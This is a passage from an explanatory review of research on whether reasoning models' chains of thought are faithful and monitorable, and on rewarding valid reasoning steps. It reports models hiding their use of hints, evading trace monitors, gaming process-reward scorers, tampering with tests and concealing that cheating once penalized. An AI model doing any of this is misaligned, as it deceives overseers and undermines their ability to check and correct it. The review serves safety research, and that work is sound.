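The hint has to suggest a different answer from the model's first choice, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had any effect. The result is the share of switched answers whose traces mention the hint.

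Anthropic researchers tested two reasoning models this way in April 2025. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often made up false arguments for these answers instead of saying that they had used the hints.

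A validity scorer may catch those arguments, because an argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake somewhere. It cannot detect that the model took a right answer from a hint if the argument for that answer is correct.

Both models are now old, and newer ones vary widely. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the share ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied greatly with the kind of hint. Averaged across models, traces mentioned 74% of hints involving the grader but only 34% of those that relied on pressure to be consistent. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned 96.4% of the grader hints and 24.2% of those that relied on its tendency to agree with people.

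DeepSeek-R1 averaged 66.6% across hint types in this test, far above the 39% that Anthropic reported. The choice of questions, hints and judge can evidently change the result a lot, so a single percentage is weak evidence of how faithful a model is in general. Comparisons between models within one test are safer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (January 2025) made such a comparison and found that reasoning models mentioned these cues much more often than models without reasoning training.

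The judges make mistakes too. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, checked their AI judge against their own annotations and found 80% agreement. But mentions of the hint were rare, so a judge could agree most of the time by answering "no mention". Only 36% of the traces that the judge marked as mentioning the hint really did, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. The false mentions and the missed ones nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of mentions may have been about right even though the judge's verdict on any one trace was unreliable.

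### Removing and replacing steps

Zaman and Srivastava's main argument is that a trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful. A model's computation is spread across a vast number of internal operations, so any prose account of it must leave things out. On this view, many traces that fail a hint test are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

They first repeated the hint test on three small models, with three kinds of hint. One was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. Another put the answer in metadata attached to the question. The third used black squares to mark the correct options in worked examples and the suggested option in the question. In every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80% of the switched answers had traces that did not mention the hint.

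They then applied two other tests to those traces. In the filler test, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the model had needed the trace. In the unlearning test, they trained a copy of the model to forget one step and asked the copy to answer the question without a trace. If the answer changed, the content of that step had contributed to the original answer.

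Many traces that had failed the hint test passed the filler test or the unlearning test. For Llama-3.2-3B, up to 60% of them passed the filler test, and at least half of those that could be given the unlearning test passed it. Gemma-3-4b had a higher pass rate on the filler test and a lower one on the unlearning test. For two larger models, up to 72% of the traces passed the filler test under the black-squares hint, but almost none did under the metadata hint, with one exception.

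These tests can also mislead. A capable model can work out the price of twelve pens without writing anything down, so it might still answer 32.40 after researchers replace its trace with dots, even if it used the steps when it had them. The answer might also change because the dots are a strange input, rather than because any particular step mattered.

Changing one step gives more specific evidence. Researchers could change 3.60 to 4.60 in the valid pen trace and let the model finish. If it answers 31.40, it relied on that step. If it still answers 32.40, it may have ignored the step, or it may have detected the mistake and corrected it without writing the correction. The invalid pen trace, where 36 minus 4.60 comes out as 32.40, is also ambiguous. A model that had already computed the right price could easily write that line, but so could one that made two unrelated mistakes.

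### A hint can work through the steps

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the written steps. They gave a model the question without the hint, along with the trace it had written when the hint was included. They also did the reverse, pairing the question that included the hint with the trace the model had written without it.

Suppose the pen question came with a hint that a professor thinks the answer is 31.40 (the figures here are invented). The trace written with the hint might contain the lines "10% of 36 is 4.60" and "36 minus 4.60 is 31.40", with no mention of the professor.

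| Question | Trace | Probability of answering 31.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 5% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 25% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 65% |

The direct effect of the hint is 20 percentage points, the difference between the second row and the first. The indirect effect is 60 points, the difference between the third row and the first. In this example, most of the hint's effect reaches the answer through a false calculation. The trace is invalid and leaves out the hint, but it helped produce the answer.

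In the real experiment with the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the traces did not mention the hint. The direct effect was usually larger for the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was usually larger for the black squares. By contrast, when Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, was given the metadata hint, the traces it wrote made the hinted answer less likely.

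This is good evidence that an unmentioned hint can shape the written steps and that those steps can affect the answer. Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is weaker. They generated 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of traces that switched to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For Gemma with the professor hint, the figure was close to 0.9 for sixteen traces. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with *k* as a sign that the hint shaped the reasoning even when the model did not mention it.

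But the measure can't fall as *k* grows, whatever the reason for the mentions. If 16 of 128 traces mention the hint, a single trace has a 12.5% chance of mentioning it, while a set of sixteen has about a 90% chance of including at least one mention. The result is therefore compatible with seven out of eight traces leaving the hint out. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the figure barely rose for the metadata and black-squares hints, which suggests that the kind of hint determines whether a model can mention it at all. They may be right, but someone checking a deployed system usually has only one trace to read.

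Their reply corrects a common overstatement, since leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the written steps are a sham. It helps less if a reader wants to know whether an answer depended on something improper. The 31.40 trace passes the causal test, but its reader still wouldn't find out about the professor. Zaman and Srivastava themselves describe the hint test as a useful measure of what a model reports.

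### Training toward one measure

If the tests measure different things, improving a model's score on one need not improve its scores on the others. For example, a model trained to mention hints might learn to mention only the kinds of hint it saw in training. Zaman and Srivastava raise this concern about an earlier method that trained models to admit when they were exploiting flaws in a reward, because the method's test cases closely resembled its training cases.

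Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report a more encouraging result with a broader training target. They rewarded traces for making the model's own output easier to predict. They tried this on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. In models without such damage, the training also made unsafe responses easier to predict from the trace and made the trace more relevant to the final answer.

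So training on one measure can improve others. However, a trace can predict the output well and still leave out the reason for it. For example, "36 minus 4.60 is 31.40" predicts the answer perfectly, whether or not a professor's suggestion influenced the model.

### When the model knows about the monitor

The wording of a prompt can change a trace without any training. For example, a model may write a different trace if a developer tells it that someone is monitoring its reasoning. How much this matters depends partly on how well the model can control what it writes in its trace.

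In March 2026, OpenAI and academic researchers introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measure this ability. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. A model's controllability is the share of its traces that follow the instruction. For the pen question, the instruction could be to work out the price without writing "discount".

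Current leading models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a wider range, up to 36.1% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models followed such instructions much more often in their final output, 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. They had usually understood the task. GPT-5.2 wrote the forbidden word "XOR", remarked that it had done so, and then used the word four more times.

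Telling the models about monitoring raised their controllability by at most four percentage points. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but warned that it did not know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low.

It did not stay low. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the later figures for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

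| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These three figures are comparable with each other because they cover traces of similar length. Comparing them with the March figures is riskier because models have less control over longer traces. OpenAI's models may not have the most control over their traces. In a forum post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) claims that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its traces better than any current model, and that nobody noticed at first because the model came out before the benchmark.

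Astra's traces also changed more when it knew about the monitor. Financial Express reports that it sometimes wrote far fewer reasoning tokens, and that some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only commands to tools. A validity scorer would have no reasoning steps to check in those attacks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

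OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how the model usually behaves. OpenAI had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary, unrelated text, and it suggests that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The later card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that this model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests.

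A model can also write in its trace that it might be in a test, even when nobody has told it so. According to Exame, OpenAI looked for such remarks in the traces of six models. Depending on the model, it found them in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes it examined from real use of its coding tool, Codex. Traces collected in a test may therefore be unrepresentative of those from real use.

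OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about how they are being evaluated. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test.

### Two findings about reinforcement learning

In OpenAI's March research, the controllability of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open model, fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. This is encouraging because, if it held in general, the training that makes models better at reasoning would also make their traces harder to manipulate.

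In November, however, OpenAI researchers reported that reinforcement learning and training on data that other models wrote can each increase controllability (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). The report covers OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia.

The two findings don't strictly contradict each other. The March result describes one small model, and the November result describes an effect that reinforcement learning can have but may not always have. The difference may come from what the training rewarded. Rewarding right answers to mathematics problems gives a model no reason to keep following side instructions about its trace, whereas broader training that rewards following instructions might strengthen that habit. Testing this guess would require giving the same starting model both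 kinds of training. Until someone does that, the OLMo result is a poor basis for expecting reinforcement learning to keep traces hard to control.

Wang, Low and colleagues also examined how well models solve problems without writing a trace. This ability improved with some changes to a model's architecture and with lower perplexity, which means the underlying model predicts text better. A model has to use the four pen steps, or something like them, only if it can't find the price silently. Validity is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer on problems that it can't solve without a trace.

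Wang, Low and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable. However, Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their traces were not more successful at evading monitors. Companies also have a financial reason to choose shorter traces. A smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a larger model with a short one and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation.

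### Judges misled by plausible traces

A judge can miss more violations when it can read the full trace. Exame reports that in a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behavior. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. According to Exame, OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the decline. The trace may have provided a plausible justification for actions that looked suspicious on their own. The institute also notes that models from the same family may share blind spots.

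This result is atypical of trace monitoring. *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that monitors with access to traces did better in practical settings than monitors given only actions, and that longer traces were usually easier to monitor. A developer can also use both methods by running the monitor once with the trace and once without, then investigating anything that either run flags. In the British test, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations, but it would have raised more false alarms.

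## What happens when validity scores become rewards

A scorer that accepts a plausible but invalid trace gives one wrong verdict, but if a developer uses its scores as training rewards, training makes similar traces more common. Training can also make the reasoning more valid. The outcome depends largely on how the developer turns the scores into a reward and how long the model trains against the same scorer.

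### Three rewards and one update

An outcome reward uses only the final answer:

outcome reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0

A process reward combines the scores of the steps, r₁ to r*ₙ*. One option is to take the lowest:

process reward = min(r₁, r₂, …, r*ₙ*)

A developer can also mix the two, with weights *a* and *b*:

mixed reward = *a* × outcome reward + *b* × process reward

Whichever reward the developer picks, GRPO compares it with the group's average to get each trace's advantage. Yang and colleagues give the standard formula for changing the model's parameters:

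direction of change = average over traces of (advantage × ∇ log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the trace, and ∇ log *p* is the direction in which log *p* rises fastest. Many recipes also subtract a penalty when the model's probabilities drift from a reference model's, usually the model before this training.

Suppose the model answers the pen question four times. It writes the valid trace, the invalid trace, a trace that carries the 4.60 through to a price of 31.40, and one that overlooks the discount and answers 36. The process reward is the lowest step score, and *a* and *b* are both 1. GRPO then gives these advantages:

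| Trace | Outcome reward | Process reward | Advantage, outcome only | Advantage, process only | Advantage, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, 32.40 | 1 | 0.95 | +1.00 | +1.72 | +1.43 |
| Invalid, 32.40 | 1 | 0.20 | +1.00 | −0.48 | +0.44 |
| Wrong discount, 31.40 | 0 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.48 | −0.87 |
| No discount, 36 | 0 | 0.10 | −1.00 | −0.77 | −1.00 |

The process reward alone favors only the valid trace. The mixed reward still makes the invalid trace more likely, because the reward for its right answer outweighs the penalty for its bad step. In this group, *b* would have to be more than three times *a* to push the invalid trace below the average. But the mixture favors the valid trace more strongly, so over many updates valid traces would become common enough to raise the average reward above the invalid trace's. In PRoSFI, Chen and colleagues push invalid traces below the average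 sooner by cutting the reward for a right answer to 0.3 if any step fails its formal check.

### Reasoning errors behind right answers

In an early study at DeepMind, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback using a language model with 70 billion parameters and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They counted wrong final answers and, separately, had people look for reasoning errors in traces whose final answer was right.

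For outcome feedback, the researchers had the model write traces and trained it on those that reached the right answer. For process feedback, they trained it to imitate human-written solutions or used a scorer trained on human labels for individual steps. They also built a scorer that predicted, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. At test time, the model wrote 96 traces per problem, and the researchers used either a majority vote or a scorer to select one.

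| Training | Choice among 96 traces | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own traces with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own traces with right answers | Outcome-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
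| Human solutions, then rewards from the outcome-trained scorer | Outcome-trained scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then rewards from the step-trained scorer | Step-trained scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, training on outcome feedback produced almost as many right answers as training the model to imitate people, but more of those answers came with faulty reasoning. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and correctly answered 12.

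The individual error rates are rough, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any single comparison. Two people rated each trace, and the 19.8% is an average. The rate is 7.9% if both raters had to mark an error and 31.7% if one was enough. For the 11.4%, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%.

Although nobody had shown the outcome-trained scorer which steps were wrong, it agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time. It agreed with the outcome labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. A model that started from a handful of examples instead of human solutions had a reasoning error rate of 5.5% when trained with this scorer's rewards, compared with 12.4% when trained directly on right answers.

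They warned against generalizing from this, and later evidence supports the warning. A scorer trained on outcomes can judge steps only if wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. In ProcessBench, few right answers to school problems had invalid traces, but more than half did in the hardest olympiad set. The experiment also optimized against the scorers far less than modern reinforcement learning does. The model went through only five rounds of writing traces, keeping the best and imitating them.

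### How training finds a scorer's mistakes

With more optimization, how a developer combines step scores starts to matter a great deal. Suppose a trace has four steps that score 0.9 each, and the model then learns to add six true but trivial steps, such as "twelve is an even number", that also score 0.9 each.

| Process reward | Four steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
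| Product | 0.66 | 0.35 |

A model can raise the sum of its step scores by padding its reasoning with unnecessary steps. It can raise the product by leaving out steps that a reader needs or by merging several into one. Padding doesn't change the minimum unless an added step scores lower than all the existing ones.

No way of combining scores helps if the scorer overrates a step that is false. Recall the hard problem on which 10% of a model's traces are valid and score 0.90, while almost all the invalid ones score 0.20. One invalid trace in a hundred contains a convincing mistake and scores 0.98. Now use the score as the reward, with a drift penalty of weight β (the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ). The model that does best under this combined objective gives each trace a probability proportional to

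starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

A smaller β lets training move further from the starting model.

| β | Average score | Share of traces that are valid |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.28 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.4% |

Going down the table, the share of valid traces rises and then collapses, but the average score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. At first, training mostly removes the obviously bad traces, and the reasoning improves. Once those are gone, training can raise the score only by replacing valid traces with overrated ones. Real training seldom reaches the optimum for a given β, so the number of updates matters too.

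### Taking credit from the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observed both effects in training runs in *Stop Summation*. When each step has its own reward, training can also give each step its own credit. By convention, this credit is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, sometimes with later rewards discounted. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest reward instead of the sum. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that lowest score as its credit, and later steps receive no credit.

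Their scorer gives wrong steps negative scores. With invented scores of that kind, the invalid pen trace would come out as follows:

| Step | Score | Credit, sum | Credit, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pens at 3 euros each cost 36 euros. | 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| 36 is more than 30, so the discount applies. | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 10% of 36 is 4.60. | −0.8 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| 36 minus 4.60 is 32.40. | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

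The sum encourages the opening step and discourages the rest, so a model can learn to write openings and stop. Cheng and colleagues report a very similar case, in which a nine-step response had three planning steps and six solution steps. Under the sum, the planning steps had credits of 0.82 to 2.54, and every solution step had a negative credit. Models trained this way learned to plan without solving the problems.

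The minimum has a cost as well. It penalizes the two valid steps before the 4.60 just as much as the 4.60 itself. Cheng and colleagues defend this on the grounds that those steps led the model to the bad one. An outcome reward spreads blame in much the same way when the answer is wrong. (In practice they use a softened minimum, close to the weighted average that Jia and colleagues use for scoring traces.)

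They trained three small Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems, with a scorer trained on PRM800K. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to around 30, below the 39.5 it had before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps:

| Base model | Before training | Outcome reward only | Process reward only | Process reward, plus answers for 10% of problems |
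|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

The process reward matched the outcome reward without using any known answers, and runs that included it needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. The five-point gain over the outcome reward in the last row overstates the benefit of mixing, since nine tenths of it comes from one competition set, AMC23. The other two models also improved, though by less, which makes it more believable that mixing helps.

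Using the minimum only delayed the problem. In every run with process rewards alone, the model eventually learned to earn high rewards without solving the problems it was given. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, this happened at step 270, when the process reward rose and the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had started to reply "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. A scorer that processes a trace from left to right can find no error in "Thank you." and cannot detect that no solution will follow. The benchmark figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they measure its performance before this happened.

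Known answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems were enough to keep training stable, because an empty reply to one of those problems earns no outcome reward. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward, training collapsed again at step 365. The model had begun to produce long, highly repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer, so they passed the answer check, and the scorer's training data contained no such repetition. Within five updates, the model's accuracy had collapsed.

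### DeepSeek's objections

DeepSeek had met similar problems before releasing R1, the reasoning model that made outcome rewards popular. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the decisions behind several research projects, lists DeepSeek's reasons for dropping process reward models early on. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A process reward that comes from a model also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model being trained raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, so the developer has to keep retraining the scorer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used no learned reward model. DeepSeek used one to reward helpfulness in the later R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model exploited it and got worse at complex reasoning.

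Cheng and colleagues' experiments support the objection about reward hacking, at least for a scorer that stays fixed while the model trains. The problem of defining a step depends more on choosing suitable tasks. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) trains models to write web pages, where each line of code can serve as a step, and takes its line-by-line penalties from a compiler, an AI judge and a program that checks code style. *The Imitation Game* (2026) has the model divide its own reasoning into steps, which solves the splitting problem, but the steps are still difficult to judge. Its experiments include two process reward models trained only on mathematics, which can give little useful reward on other kinds of reasoning, according to the paper.

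### Rewarding reasoning only when the program works

A developer can also restrict when the process reward counts. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, train models to reason about a programming task and then write the program. Their reward includes a score for the reasoning only if the program passes all its tests:

reward = format + outcome + (process if outcome = 1, otherwise 0)

The format and outcome terms are each 0 or 1, and the process term lies between 0 and 1. If the three terms were simply added, a failed program with reasoning that scores 1 would get the same reward as a working program with reasoning that scores 0. With the condition, a working program always gets a higher reward than a failed one.

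The condition also lets the model keep learning from problems it reliably gets right, where its traces differ only in the quality of their reasoning. If all four traces for the pen question end in 32.40, the outcome rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Adding process scores of 0.95 for two valid traces and 0.20 for two invalid ones changes the advantages to +1, +1, −1 and −1.

To train the scorer, Fan and colleagues had a language model write reasoning and then produce improved and damaged versions by changing its factual accuracy, rigor or coherence. The scorer learned to prefer the better version in each pair. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, which averaged 50.4% on their coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training on format and outcomes, and 58.5% with the conditional process reward. When they used plain addition instead, the process reward rose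 to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while the model's programming performance stagnated. Weighting the process reward by the share of tests passed also did worse than the strict condition.

These are good results for program correctness, but they are weaker evidence about validity. Fan and colleagues judged the trained model mainly by its test results, and their evidence about its reasoning consists of examples and scores from the same scorer that supplied the reward. That scorer was weak. Given a sound and a flawed piece of model-written reasoning about the same problem, it picked the sound one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A general-purpose reward model picked the sound one 61.6% of the time but worked less well as a training reward. So accuracy on such a test is a poor guide to how useful a scorer will be in training, and a weak scorer can apparently help when a strict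 check limits the damage it can do.

### A scorer for proofs and a check on its criticisms

A proof has no separate final answer, so checking the answer can't serve as a safeguard. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek, which had earlier given up on process reward models, built a scorer for whole proofs instead. This avoids having to define a step, but DeepSeek had to accept the work of retraining the scorer.

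They began with 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs. A model wrote proofs, and mathematicians gave a sample of them 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The scorer writes a list of the problems it finds and then its own score. In training, it earned

1 − |its score − the experts' score|

and nothing if it ignored the required format.

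The scorer can earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it invents the faults it cites. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the scorer's criticisms, and trained a second scorer to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first scorer's reward by this judgment. The average quality of its criticisms, as rated by the second scorer, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. Because the second scorer's judgments were also part of the reward, some of the gain may reflect the second scorer's mistakes.

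Next they trained the prover. When they had asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate scorer easily found flaws. They made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high if the prover's verdict on its own proof matches the scorer's and the faults it lists are real. Some typical cases, assuming that the scorers are right and that an honest assessment gets full marks:

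| Proof | Prover's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps | Minor gaps | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps | Complete | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | Fatal flaw | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | Complete | 0 |

The prover always gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and it gets the highest reward for repairing the flaw. It therefore does best by looking for errors in its proof and fixing them before it submits.

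As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the scorer had to improve too. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling of new proofs. They ran the scorer several times on each proof to get several scored analyses, then had the second scorer vote on every criticism. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survived this check, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof got a 1. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgment but don't report how often. The risk is that every analysis misses the same gap. The procedure would then label the flawed proof complete, and the next version of the scorer would learn to accept it.

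Experts graded the system's proofs from several contests. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on another 91 problems, but its own scorer did that grading, so the contest results are much better evidence.

The contest results don't isolate the effect of the reward, because part of the system's success comes from search. For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, ran 64 checks on each, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds or until one passed every check. This search is also a demanding test of the scorer, because it repeatedly selects the proofs that the scorer rates highest. According to Shao and colleagues, the problems that experts considered fully solved had proofs that passed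 all 64 checks, so the scorer appears to have worked well on these contests.

### Arguments that are easy to check

Shao and colleagues wait for the prover to find the scorer's weaknesses and then retrain the scorer. An older approach is to search for those weaknesses deliberately. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, training models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems.

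A model was first rewarded only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the model's training.

The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the prover then wrote solutions in one of two roles. The "helpful" role gave the highest rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, while the "sneaky" role gave them for incorrect solutions that convinced it. In the version that worked best, any solution less convincing than average received a reward of −1. A more convincing solution received the verifier's score as its reward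 if it was correct or incorrect as the role required, and the negative of that score otherwise. The sneaky solutions then helped train the next verifier.

Over the rounds, attackers needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover grew more accurate, and people with the same time limit became better and faster at judging its solutions, which by the end were as easy to judge as the starting model's. The tradeoff was that the helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained on answers alone. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, though Kirchner and colleagues caution that this part of their human study had design flaws.

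A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's compute worked well, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

Kirchner and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct. A helpful prover could therefore earn full marks for the invalid pen trace if the verifier found it convincing. Their method rewards arguments whose conclusions a weaker reader can judge correctly, which overlaps with validity on school problems but isn't the same thing. Bakker and Anwar found in 2026 that traces become easier to monitor when training rewards them for making the output predictable, which suggests that the general idea still works on newer models.

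### Better reasoning or only a better score

A model's reward can rise because it reasons better or because it has learned to fool its grader. To tell which, a developer needs a second measure that is not part of the reward. Uesato and colleagues used human raters, and Shao and colleagues used contest experts. Chen and colleagues used formal verification as the reward and a separate AI judge to measure validity, so their 2026 results are the clearest recent evidence that a validity reward can improve reasoning without reducing accuracy. Cheng and colleagues and Fan and colleagues checked mainly answers and programs. Their process rewards helped models solve problems, but nobody knows how many more of the steps were valid.

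*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares training on verified results with training on measures of the model's own confidence, which involve no outside check. With verified rewards, performance on a programming benchmark improved steadily, reaching 15.4% at step 100. A model rewarded for certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200, and models trained on confidence learned to cut their outputs short. Confidence is not validity, so these results support the case against unanchored process rewards only by analogy, but the short outputs resemble Cheng and colleagues' "Thank you."

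Rewarding validity is most likely to improve reasoning when a program can verify each step, as in Chen and colleagues' logic puzzles. With a learned scorer, the prospects are reasonable if known answers or tests limit the reward for a bad trace, or if experts and fresh examples keep correcting the scorer as the model changes. The prospects are poor when a fixed scorer is the only source of reward and training runs for a long time, and worse still when the tasks differ from those the scorer was trained on. Even then, early training may do some good. Cheng and colleagues could see the turning point at step 270 because they tracked correct answers, which did not affect the reward. Open-ended proofs and legal arguments offer no such record, so a developer would have to pay experts to read samples throughout training to know when to stop.

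## When rewarding the trace makes it less informative

The models that learned to reply "Thank you." were exploiting their scorer's mistakes. Rewarding the trace can do harm even when the scorer makes no mistakes, because a model may change what it writes without changing how it gets its answer. The trace then scores better, but readers learn less from it.

### Penalizing signs of cheating

The best-known example comes from programming. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), Baker and colleagues trained a reasoning model to complete unfinished software so that it passed a set of tests. The model sometimes cheated by interfering with the tests, and it often stated this plan in its trace. A second model, GPT-4o, monitored the first and caught far more of the cheating when it could read the trace as well as the model's actions.

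Baker and colleagues then penalized the model when the monitor found signs of cheating in its trace. At first, the model cheated less than one trained without the penalty and completed more tasks honestly. But some cheating continued, and the monitor could detect almost none of it. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on the traces of leading models. It found that light pressure could improve a model, but urged extreme caution even then, because developers would struggle to tell when the model had started hiding its intentions.

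The penalty depended only on the trace, so Baker and colleagues could study the effect of pressure on the trace in isolation. A monitor that also checked the software could have penalized the cheating itself.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives two reasons why traces tend to stay informative if nobody penalizes them. The model loses nothing by writing down an idea, and training favors traces that help it reach a good answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that rewarding verifiable answers can even make traces easier to monitor, although training on very hard tasks brought almost no gain. Adding a reward for the trace itself may make it less informative, so it matters which rewards have this effect.

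### Aligned, orthogonal and conflicting rewards

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict the damage before training. Earlier experiments had disagreed, with pressure on the trace making it less informative in some cases but not in others. The researchers split the reward into two terms:

total reward = output reward + trace reward

The output reward favors whatever computation produces a good result, while the trace reward depends only on the text. The researchers assume that a model's traces contain the important steps when training begins. They ask whether text that earns a high trace reward can still describe the computation that earns a high output reward. The table gives an example of each possible answer for the pen problem, where the output reward is 1 for the right price.

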